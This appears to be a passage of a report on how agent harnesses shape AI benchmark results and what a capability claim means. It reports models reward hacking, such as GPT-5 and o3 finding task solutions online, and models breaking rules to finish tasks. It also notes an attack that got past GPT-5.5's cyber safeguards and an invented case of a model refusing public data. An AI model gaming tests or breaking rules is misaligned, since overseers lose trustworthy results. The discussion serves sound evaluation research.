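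| *Harness-Bench* | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 tasks, 1 run each | 39 points |
| *Autolab* | 4 models, 3 harnesses | 25 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.43 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 3 models, 2 or 3 harnesses each | 36 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.055 in the reported averages |

### Missing functions as an explanation

The gap between harnesses may be large when one lacks something the task needs, and small when they all supply it. The two AutoLab studies fit this idea well. AutoLab rewards an agent that keeps measuring and improving. In the first study, one harness prompted the model to continue and another did not. The second study's harnesses are mature products that return failed commands to the model, shorten long histories and help it keep track of its tasks. The researchers also told every agent to save its work after each iteration and keep a journal, which may have encouraged persistence. But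 the second study also used newer models, which may have needed less prompting to continue.

METR's result is also consistent with this. All four of its harnesses let the model act, read the result and try again. METR also modified Claude Code and Codex to tell the model how many tokens remained and to automatically retry requests to the model that timed out. Without these additions, the comparison might have been less even.

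Other results are harder to explain this way. When Qwen ran in Goose, it repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose does not have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line, but Qwen often failed to find that option. This mistake accounts for only part of Qwen's low score. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs in Goose and found calls to the missing tool in 33 tasks, or about 13%. Even if all those tasks would otherwise have earned full marks, the mistake would explain only about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other tasks, Qwen worked out the main decisions but never wrote the files.

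A harness can also implement a function badly. Nanobot has compaction, but in 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it replaced a tool call's result with a compaction notice before the model had received the result. In one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of the program and made its first change only at request 46. On a checklist of functions, Nanobot would count as having memory management, although here the feature removed information the model needed.

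The most puzzling case is in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, with four runs per task. On ClawMark, a set of 100 office workflows that extend over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 averaged 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex. Every Codex run ended normally with work that could be graded, so crashes do not explain the difference. Codex also does not seem to lack anything essential, since two other models averaged 58 and 61 in it.

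The researchers looked for runs in which Kimi planned an action in its private reasoning but then sent a reply without one. This happened in about 7% of its runs in Codex, 40% in Pi CLI and none in OpenCode. Its score in Pi CLI was also about 12. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so this mistake can't explain a gap of 58 points, and the cause remains unknown.

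Removing tools from a harness sometimes improves an agent's performance. The software company Vercel reported that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2, according to Zhang and colleagues in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

Together, these cases suggest that the result depends on whether a particular model gets what it needs in a form it can use. This explanation covers more of the evidence but is harder to test, because researchers who look for a missing or unsuitable function only after they have found a gap will usually be able to name one.

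A better test is to predict which harness will suit each model best. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose a harness for each model, then measured the result on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.6 percentage points, while the average score hardly changed. The best harness for a model is therefore partly predictable, but the typical benefit is much smaller than in the extreme cases.

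### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the binding constraint thesis. It holds that on long tasks, when the models are about equally capable, the choice of harness often affects the score as much as the choice of model, or more. Write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* in harness *H*. They compare two quantities:

- HV, the variance of *B* across harnesses for one model, averaged over the models
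- MV, the variance of *B* across models in one harness, averaged over the harnesses

They also ran their three models on the same 100 software repairs in two harnesses more elaborate than the minimal one described earlier, twice in each. The "improved" harness adds context compression and structured retries to the minimal one. The "full" harness also checks the model's work, detects repeated actions and can return to a saved state.

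| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

HV was 7.8 times as large as MV. All three models improved with each step up in the harness, by 8.5 to 13 points overall, so the effect of the harness is probably real. But the ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. The researchers deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which makes MV small, and harnesses that range from bare to elaborate, which makes HV large.

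They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the three models were equally good, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 reversals in nine comparisons.

The general tasks in *Harness-Bench* cover more models and use harnesses that people work with in practice. Applied to the published averages of the eight highest-scoring models, the same formula gives an HV of about 4.3 and an MV of about 4.5, so the choice of harness and the choice of model mattered about equally. Adding one weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, reduces the ratio of HV to MV to about 0.3. In the study of 66 configurations, too, the harness could reverse the order of the two leading models on Terminal-Bench 4, but no harness lifted DeepSeek V4 Pro out of last place.

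The small effects are harder to reconcile with the thesis. In *Beyond Final Scores*, the averages of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differed by 0.076 when both ran in Claude Code, while changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's average by at most 0.019. Zhang and colleagues say that a long-task experiment would count against their thesis if results varied more between comparable models than between harnesses. They could reply that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are not comparable enough, but without an independent test of comparability, they could say that whenever models differ. They acknowledge this problem, noting that the leaderboard scores they use to select comparable models also depend on the harness.

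When two models' scores differ by only a few points, a change of harness can easily reverse their order, so a small lead is poor evidence that one model is better if the two were tested in different harnesses.

### From never solved to solved

A new harness can raise an agent's average score without making any new task possible. Suppose the average over 100 tasks rises from 40% to 60% when the harness changes. The agent's chance of success may have risen from 40% to 60% on every task, or 20 tasks may have gone from impossible to certain while the rest stayed the same. Only the second case fits OpenAI's description of capabilities that do not appear in a test at all.

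Repeated runs can distinguish these two cases. With four runs per task, an agent with a 40% chance on every task would solve about 87 of 100 tasks at least once, and one with a 60% chance would solve about 97. If each agent instead always solved the same tasks and never the others, the number would rise from 40 to 60. METR's time horizons, the pass rates of Vats and Golev, Starace's main results and Kimi's rise on AutoLab are all averages, so they don't show which case applies. *Beyond Final Scores* reports both Kimi's average and its best of three runs, and the best run varied less between harnesses than the average did. The harness therefore seems to have affected how reliably Kimi found good solutions more than whether it could find them.

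*When Agents Fail* gives the most useful figures. It reports the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of four runs on four benchmarks with simple pass-or-fail grading. The benchmarks are SWE-bench-45 (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), VitaBench (customer-service tasks over many turns) and LOCA-Bench (planning tasks with very long records). Each cell in the table shows the lowest and highest result among the four harnesses.

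| Model | SWE-bench-45 | Terminal-Bench 2 | VitaBench | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 40–47% | 51–62% | 69–77% | 40–76% |
| MiniMax M3 | 56–82% | 46–55% | 76–78% | 21–93% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 29–67% | 45–60% | 66–72% | 17–87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31–44% | 40–47% | 52–60% | 15–71% |

The gap is below 15 points in ten of the 16 cells. In five it is 36 points or more, and four of those are on LOCA-Bench, although the models and harnesses were the same across benchmarks. An evaluator could not have predicted this pattern from the model or the harness alone. Codex was the best harness for all four models on LOCA-Bench but the worst for Kimi on SWE-bench-45.

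MiniMax M3 solved 70 of the 75 LOCA-Bench tasks at least once in Codex, but only 16 in Pi CLI. It therefore solved at least 54 tasks in Codex that it failed in all four Pi CLI runs. Four failures don't prove that a task was impossible in Pi CLI, but an agent with a 50% chance of success would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time, so on most of these tasks its chance must have been well below half. Context management may explain the difference, since LOCA-Bench's records are long, but the experiment compared complete harnesses and did not isolate the cause.

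If a report counts only full marks, a model can score zero on a set of tasks even when it has completed most of the work. *Harness-Bench* includes 26 tasks with images or other media, which seven of the models attempted once in each harness. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on none of them in Nanobot, but its average score there was 66, close to the 69 it reached in its best harness. Kimi K3 also earned full marks on none of them in Codex, compared with eight in OpenClaw, but it did worse in general in Codex, where its average was 28 against 73 in OpenClaw.

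## Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the system

MiniMax M3 solved many planning tasks in Codex that it never solved in Pi CLI. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the Pi CLI test missed any capability. On this view, MiniMax with Codex and MiniMax with Pi CLI are different systems, and only the first can do the tasks. If a model succeeds only with help, its success may be due to the harness.

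The objection challenges the assumption that a claim about capability can apply beyond the one setup an evaluator tested. If every harness creates a new system with its own capabilities, evaluators can't use success in a better harness to interpret a score of zero in a worse one.

### What "capability" means

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for example, treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which evaluators can observe directly. This makes the sceptic right by definition, because a hidden capability becomes a contradiction in terms. The agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time would lack the capability in one pass and have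 it with three tries per step, although the model is the same. An evaluator who wants to predict how a model will do in somebody else's harness needs a concept of capability that carries over between setups.

Psychological testing offers one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and of which more is always better. In the standard formula, a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* with probability

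*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Performance is what the system does in a particular setup, such as finishing 1.2% of runs in one pass. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when the conditions stay the same. Some definitions of capability include a minimum level of reliability. For example, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success within a computing budget to reach a threshold, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

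Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and too much of a propensity can hurt performance as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so both get the question wrong even if they can do the arithmetic. The researchers therefore multiply two curves like the one above, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the propensity is between a lower and an upper limit. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted results better than either did alone.

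An agent's persistence looks like a propensity in this sense. DeepSeek and MiMo had too little of it and ended runs with most of their budget unused. Models in *Unfinished-Bench* had so much that they broke rules to complete their assignments. A harness that asks a model to continue probably changes how long it tries rather than what it knows how to do.

### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed philosophical account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They define the model as the mathematical function that its architecture and trained parameters compute. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt and the method for choosing the next token. A harness would normally be a background condition too.

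Harding and Sharadin define capability conditionally. A model can do X if there are background conditions under which, across many examples of X, it reliably succeeds whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. More loosely, the model would reliably succeed if it tried. They use "trying" as shorthand and take no position on whether models have intentions.

Because the definition requires success only under some suitable conditions, failure in one harness can't by itself refute the claim that a model has a capability. The requirement that the model be trying prevents the opposite mistake of treating any correct answer as evidence of the capability. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the model is adding by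 changing the input. If it is, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that always answers 57 fails the first check, and a model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish between getting a model to attempt the right task and making its attempts more likely to succeed. They suggest that worked examples in a prompt partly do the first, whereas asking the model to reason step by step does the second. By the same reasoning, a message to continue keeps an agent trying, while a preserved record makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

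Harding and Sharadin's account is harder to apply to long runs than to arithmetic. They would discard outputs that were not attempts, but an agent that works for an hour and then declares the task impossible has certainly attempted something. They leave open how to test whether a system that uses language models as components is trying. Conditional definitions also have an old problem in that something might succeed if it tried but be unable to try. Their example is a model whose training prevents it from ever attempting hate speech. One possible fix is to require that the model have a reasonable probability of taking the action that leads to success. An agent would then not count as capable of a task that it could finish only by an approach it never proposes.

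Harding and Sharadin partly support the sceptic. They regard the boundary of the model as largely a convention and say that especially complex software around a model may amount to a new model. The harness that raised Qwen's scores, which had a manager, an executor and an auditor, might be complex enough to count as one.

*Capabilities* (2024), a philosophical classification of the term, implies another test of whether a capability belongs to the model or to the system. On that account, a student who learns a programming language can lose the skill only through a physical change in her brain. GPT-6 Astra scored far lower in ARC Prize's Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter harness, but its parameters were the same in both. By this test, the model lost no capability, although the combination of model and harness changed and could do less. So the sceptic is right that there are two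 systems, but that doesn't mean nothing carries over from one to the other.

### An agent that forgets its work

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone tested AI agents. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Poor control of their hands may have hidden what they knew.

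Firestone counts limited memory among the things that limit performance. A native speaker can lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses and still know the grammar. When an agent loses its plan because the harness deleted it, the failure is even weaker evidence of a missing capability, since the limit isn't in the model at all. The size of the context window is a property of the model, but the harness controls what goes into it.

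Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that a difference that remains in a fair test is more likely to be real.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's. One experiment used passages whose last word depends on the whole text. In the first version, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct last word. In the second, they put a question about the most likely next word before the passage, so the model also had to interpret the question.

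Models generally scored lower on the versions with extra demands, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, though one model family, Pythia, showed little sign of it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training, in two of the areas, and found that the simpler tests revealed its abilities earlier.

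If the same holds for agents, a harness that forces a model to reconstruct its work should hurt weaker models more. Starace's results for the Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Hu and Frank did not test agents, and they call their notion of a task demand informal.

It helps to distinguish a test's extra demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while a story around the sum adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic. Whether remembering is an extra demand depends on the capability being tested. It is one for an agent that is supposed to repair a certain kind of bug. But if the claim is that an agent can run a project for a week without help, keeping track of the work is part of the skill, and forgetting is a real failure.

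Even then, the standard should be realistic. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. Few programmers could finish a thousand-step repair without writing anything down. But the comparison with humans doesn't always favour the model, since ARC Prize's human testers managed without a scratch pad.

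### Four kinds of help

Harnesses differ greatly in how much they add to what the model already has.

| What the harness does | What comes from outside the model | What a success shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's own notes | Storage | It can do the work if it has somewhere to keep its results |
| Reports errors | The fact that something went wrong | It can find and repair the fault once it knows of one |
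| Supplies the plan | The method, or the order of the work | It can carry out the plan, though perhaps not devise one |
| Checks every step against the right answer | The answer, one piece at a time | Possibly nothing |

The case for crediting the model is clearest with notes. Astra's shorthand notes on positions and unfinished plans contained only what the model had worked out itself. Error reports give the model a little outside information. openJiuwen reported that Kimi's image-editing command had timed out, but a person at the same screen would also have noticed that nothing was happening, and Kimi still had to work out why.

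Whether planning counts as the model's capability depends on who wrote the plan. In Starace's planning harness, the model wrote its own plan, so the planning was also the model's work. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the researchers supplied the strategy in every call. That success shows GPT-4.1 mini could apply a rule very accurately with the help of voting, but not that it could have found the rule.

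When a system includes a checker, it is harder to decide how much of the capability belongs to the model. The twelve tests in the averages program act as a checker, but they show only whether the program works, not what the corrected line is. Almost no random string of characters would pass them, so a model that passes has contributed a great deal. When there are few possible answers and the checker can eliminate them one by one, success is due mainly to the checker.

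### A random guesser with a perfect checker

In a hypothetical task with 20 steps, each step has four options, and only one is right. The agent chooses at random. After every guess, a perfect checker reports whether it was right, and the harness keeps each correct choice. A step takes four guesses on average, so the whole task takes about 80.

Without the checker, the guesser has to submit complete sequences and learns only whether each one is right. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, so it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, which would take about 35,000 years at one attempt per second. The guesser starts with no knowledge of the sequence in either case, so the ability comes from the checker.

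Harding and Sharadin's test gives the same result. They discuss a similar imaginary model, which produces every token at random, and say that very few claims about its abilities are true. Rewording the question can change what the guesser picks, so its picks don't count as attempts at the task. But the guesser and checker together pass the test, so the system has an ability that the model lacks. The sequence the checker accepts changes when the right answers change, but not when only the wording does.

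Memory helps an agent far less when it has little useful to remember. If the guesser recorded every failed sequence and never repeated one, it would still need about 550 billion attempts on average. Voting wouldn't help it either, because no option would tend to get more votes than the others.

Most real agents fall between the guesser and an agent that needs no help. The next table compares the guesser with the agent that gets each step right 80% of the time. Both have the perfect checker and keep their finished steps, and each try is independent.

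| Tries allowed per step | Random guesser finishes | 80% agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About one run in a trillion | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 85% |
| 10 | 31% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 94% | Almost 100% |

With three tries, the same help is almost useless to the guesser, so the agent deserves most of the credit for the 85%. With 20 tries, the two score almost the same, although the guesser still uses about three times as many guesses.

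A rough calculation can estimate how much of a correct result comes from the agent and how much from the checker. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so the whole sequence of 20 choices takes 40. An agent that gets the sequence right in one pass 1.2% of the time, or once in 87 attempts, contributes about 34 of those bits, and the checker has to contribute the other 6. Real tasks rarely have a countable number of options, so the calculation is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of an actual harness.

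Some ordinary settings have nearly the same effect as the perfect checker. If an evaluator sets the Inspect testing software to accept four submissions on a question with four options, a guesser that never repeats an answer will score 100%.

### Tests for assigning credit

An evaluator can run a much weaker agent in the same harness. If that agent also succeeds, the harness probably accounts for most of the success. In the study of 66 configurations, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than a tenth of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in every harness, while Claude Opus 5 solved far more with the same harnesses. Those harnesses therefore can't solve most of the tasks by themselves. By contrast, the program that replays human moves in the ARC-AGI-3 public games would give any agent a perfect score.

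A random agent is the easiest comparison to run, but it suits only tasks with a fixed set of options. Random text almost never forms a useful command, so a random agent would score zero in nearly any coding harness, even one that already contained most of the solution. A small language model that can use the tools is a better choice. But its failure would not prove that the harness adds nothing, because a weak model may be unable to use the help.

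Another test is to remove features one at a time. This shows which features the agent needs but not always how much each one contributes. Suppose the random guesser keeps its perfect checker but has to start again after every wrong guess. By the formula for restarting agents, it now needs about 1.5 trillion single guesses. Removing the checker instead is just as damaging, so the whole success could be attributed to either the checker or the ability to keep progress. Features can also replace each other. An agent with both a notes file and its retained reasoning might lose little if either were removed but a lot if both were.

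Testing every combination of features solves this problem, but the number of versions to test grows quickly. Five features that can each be on or off make 32 versions of the harness. Combinations can still matter, though. Two changes to plain continuation each lowered DeepSeek's coverage when made alone but raised it when made together.

An evaluator has to ask what task-specific information the harness adds, because removing features would not show that the checker contains the answers while the saved progress only stores them. The evaluator can find out by listing everything that someone would have to rewrite before using the harness on a different task. The list would include a plan for the Towers of Hanoi, but not compaction or a time limit on commands.

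The evaluator can also change the task so that the built-in help is wrong, for example by giving the agent a plan with one faulty step. An agent that notices the fault and works around it understands more than the plan contained, while one that follows the plan into the error was probably relying on the plan rather than its own reasoning. Success on tasks that the designers never saw is further evidence that the capability belongs to the model. For example, when the Duke University harness helped Opus 4.6 with a game the harness's designers had not used, the model still had to discover the rules itself.

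Help meant only to simplify a test can also give the model information. In some experiments, Hu and Frank compared free answers with choices from a fixed list. The model doesn't have to produce an answer when it has a list, but the list includes the right one. Hu and Frank warn that such lists can introduce their own distortions.

By these tests, the sceptic's objection is strong when a checker has the answers and partly right when the plan comes from outside the model. It is weak when the help consists of notes, retained reasoning and plain error messages, which account for many of the gains from harnesses.

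### Why the answer depends on the question

An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned should credit it only with what it contributes, but this distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know what could happen in the world. Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that could not create it on its own. They add that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern, so the required reliability depends on the ability.

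A burglar with no skill can open a safe whose dial clicks at every correct number, because the safe acts as a perfect checker. The owner's loss is the same whether or not the burglar deserves credit. But most safes don't click, so a test that used a clicking one would exaggerate the danger from unskilled burglars. Risk assessors therefore have to ask whether an attacker would also have the help provided in the test. An attacker would usually have access to a saved record or a list of common tools, but usually not to confirmation of every correct step.

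What a test result means also depends on the stakes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same classification test means something different in a hospital than in a service that recommends entertainment. A hospital would want to know how reliable the complete system is, including any person who checks its output.

The system can also be less capable than the model. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. The filtered system can't deliver harmful outputs, but the model inside it can still produce them. A developer worried about ordinary customers can test the filtered system, but one worried that somebody might steal the parameters and run the model without the filter has to test the model.

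## What a failed evaluation shows

One valid success is enough to show that a system can do a task. Failures show only that it did not do the task in those runs, with the harness and budget used. Saying that the system *cannot* do the task implies that it would also fail in every setup nobody tried.

A success does not show that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds once in ten runs can do the task but is too unreliable to depend on. Researchers at Princeton University warn in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that a single run can greatly overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance.

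### Successes that do not count

A success is valid only if the agent did the work that the evaluator meant to measure. Agents sometimes earn credit through a shortcut in the task or the grader, which evaluators call reward hacking. For example, NIST, the American standards institute, reviewed runs on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same.

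Cheating can distort a result as much as a poor harness can, but it makes the model look better. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only the legitimate successes.

The scoring rule mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure is not a usable estimate.

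Counting a cheated run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating and taken the shortcut because it was quicker. The run is weak evidence that the model can or can't do the task. Closing the shortcut and running the task again is better. NIST recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the task's instructions and checking transcripts for cheating.

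Evaluators who read only the failed runs will correct the errors that lowered the score and miss those that raised it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

### Whether anyone can test a claim of inability

If evaluators can blame any failure on the harness, it seems no result could count against the claim that a model has a capability. A developer could answer every low score by claiming that the model would do better with a harness nobody has built yet.

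The objection is right that no finite number of tests can show that a model would fail in every possible harness. But few decisions require showing that. A company that is about to release a model needs to know what its likely users could do with it, given their tools, money and skill. If anyone completes a task within those limits, the claim that such users can't do it is false.

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation include a check of this kind. At the end of a test, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tests this declaration by trying to improve the performance itself.

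People who blame the harness for a failure can make their claim testable by naming the missing function and predicting that the model will succeed once the harness has it. If the model still fails, that explanation was wrong or incomplete. After several such predictions have failed, the claim that some other, unnamed fault is responsible deserves little weight.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain capability. If it does, a weak harness would reveal it 30% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. Neither harness produces false successes. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability is

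- weak harness: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%
- strong harness: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Both tests produce the same zero, but the failure in the weak harness should hardly change the evaluator's mind.

#### Failures of the model's own

Transcripts can show whether the model or the setup caused a failure. METR's guidelines sort the causes into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a harness that accidentally cuts off the instructions, or an agent that gives up with most of its budget left.
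- Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task but may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will miss mistakes.

METR also suggests that a bad habit is more likely to be spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it, and if the model usually errs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably needs only an instruction, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates their difficulty has a problem with judgement, which is harder to fix.

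Even a "real" failure in this sense may not be caused by the model's limits, since METR includes failures that would take a more sophisticated harness to fix. One of its examples is an agent that can't compress everything it needs for a long task into the context window. Compaction has since improved results on such tasks, so a failure that seemed real in 2024 might be considered spurious now.

#### A limit for particular users

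Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how evaluators can estimate an upper limit on what attackers could achieve with a model. A red team at least as capable as the attackers plays their part. If the red team fails, the attackers would probably fail too.

The argument depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with those of the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and be more skilled. If this team failed, that would be evidence that lone attackers would fail too. It would not be evidence of what the whole machine learning research community might eventually achieve, because the team could not stand in for that many researchers.

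### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that evaluators may want to support, and recommends a different choice of harness for each.

| Claim | Example | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The model can complete this type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use |
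| Controlled comparison | Model A does better than model B under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set that the evaluator chooses in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
| Safeguard robustness | The model's protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | A setup that produces the strongest attack this attacker could credibly make |

Testing every model in the same harness rules out harness differences as an explanation for a difference in scores. But the choice of harness can still favor one model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, switched order between OpenHands and PI. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use several harnesses and to choose them before seeing the results.

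Testing models in the same harness can mislead an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do. Suppose two models both score zero in a harness without compaction. The comparison may be fair because they worked under the same conditions, but either model might do the task if the harness preserved its plans. The evaluator could report that the models scored the same under those conditions, but not that both lack the capability.

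OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good use of a fixed setup. METR applies the same tasks and scoring to every model, and it retested models when it changed its testing software. But the harness can vary between models. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a suitable harness and corrects spurious failures, then runs the main test on separate tasks. This gives each model a reasonable chance to show what it can do while keeping the tasks comparable.

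A weak test setup can also make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI describes a test in which experts at Britain's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used a custom harness that preserved the pattern over many turns. A test with simple prompts might have recorded no successful attacks. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger from attackers with fewer resources.

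### How much budget is enough

A failure is better evidence that an agent can't do a task if more tokens would not have helped. Evaluators can check this by repeating the test with several token budgets and seeing whether the score stops rising.

According to OpenAI, performance in a cyber-range study by the AI Security Institute rose by up to 59% when the institute increased the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and it was still rising at 100 million. The result is therefore a lower limit on what the models could do. The 59% was the largest gain, and others may have been much smaller.

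OpenAI does not say what the 59% measures. For other results on a simulated network with 32 steps, the institute (AISI) reports the average number of steps completed. If the 59% is a relative increase in that average, a model that had averaged 10 steps would have reached about 16. If it is an increase of 59 percentage points, the model would have completed about 19 more of the 32 steps. Under either reading, the figure doesn't show how often a model finished a whole range.

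Counting the steps an agent completes helps to interpret a score of zero. If the agent never finishes but gets further each time the budget grows, it may eventually succeed with a larger budget. If it stops at the same step with every budget, the evaluator should examine that step.

A score that levels off does not prove that the model has reached its limit. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek made almost no progress after 500 turns when the harness only prompted it to continue, but runs with fresh summaries went further on average. Evaluators should therefore attribute the limit to the model and harness together.

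A failed evaluation applies only to the version of the model that was tested. AISI reports that no model had completed its "Cooling Tower" range until a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier report that no model could complete the range would now be out of date.

#### The cost of a success

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *q*, the average cost of a success is

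*c* / *q*.

The agent from the 20-step example succeeds in about 1.2% of runs without retries and 85% with them. If a run costs $2 without retries and $2.50 with them, the average cost per success is about $173 without retries and $3 with them.

An evaluator who pays for ten runs without retries spends $20 and will probably see no success. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 500 runs and would have a 99.7% chance of at least one. A 1.2% success rate is close to useless for a task that matters only if an agent does it routinely. But it may be a serious concern if one success is enough to cause harm, the attacker can recognise that success, and failed attempts don't hinder the attacker in other ways, such as by alerting the victim.

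Cost per success can mislead when an agent's success rate varies between tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the mixed third. An average cost over all the tasks would make success on the failed ones seem affordable, although there is no evidence that any number of attempts in that setup would achieve it.

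When no run succeeds, the result gives only a lower limit on the cost of a success. When Kang and colleagues ended DeepSeek's runs at the first stop response, none of 63 runs reached the hardest goal, at an average of $0.21 per run. At 95% confidence, the success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, so a success might cost as little as $4.50. With their full method, a run cost $2.82 and DeepSeek reached the hardest goal on two tasks. Each task had three runs, so between two and six runs succeeded, at a cost of very roughly $30 to $90 per success. Many short runs could therefore still be the cheaper way to reach the hardest goal.

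### Working through a result of 0 out of 10

Suppose an agent has to reproduce the main result of a published study from the study's data and code, which takes about 200 steps, and it fails all ten runs. Even if every run was a fair test, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

#### Reading the transcripts

The evaluator reads every run and writes down why it failed, as METR recommends. In this invented case, the reasons are as follows.

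| Runs | Reason for the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The connection to the model's provider broke | Run the task again |
| 1 | The model refused to work with medical data | Explain that the data are public, and run it again |
| 2 | The agent waited for a user's approval, but there was no user | Explain that nobody will reply, and run it again |
| 2 | The harness dropped the task's instructions | Store the instructions separately, and run it again |
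| 4 | The agent chose the wrong statistical method | Keep the result |

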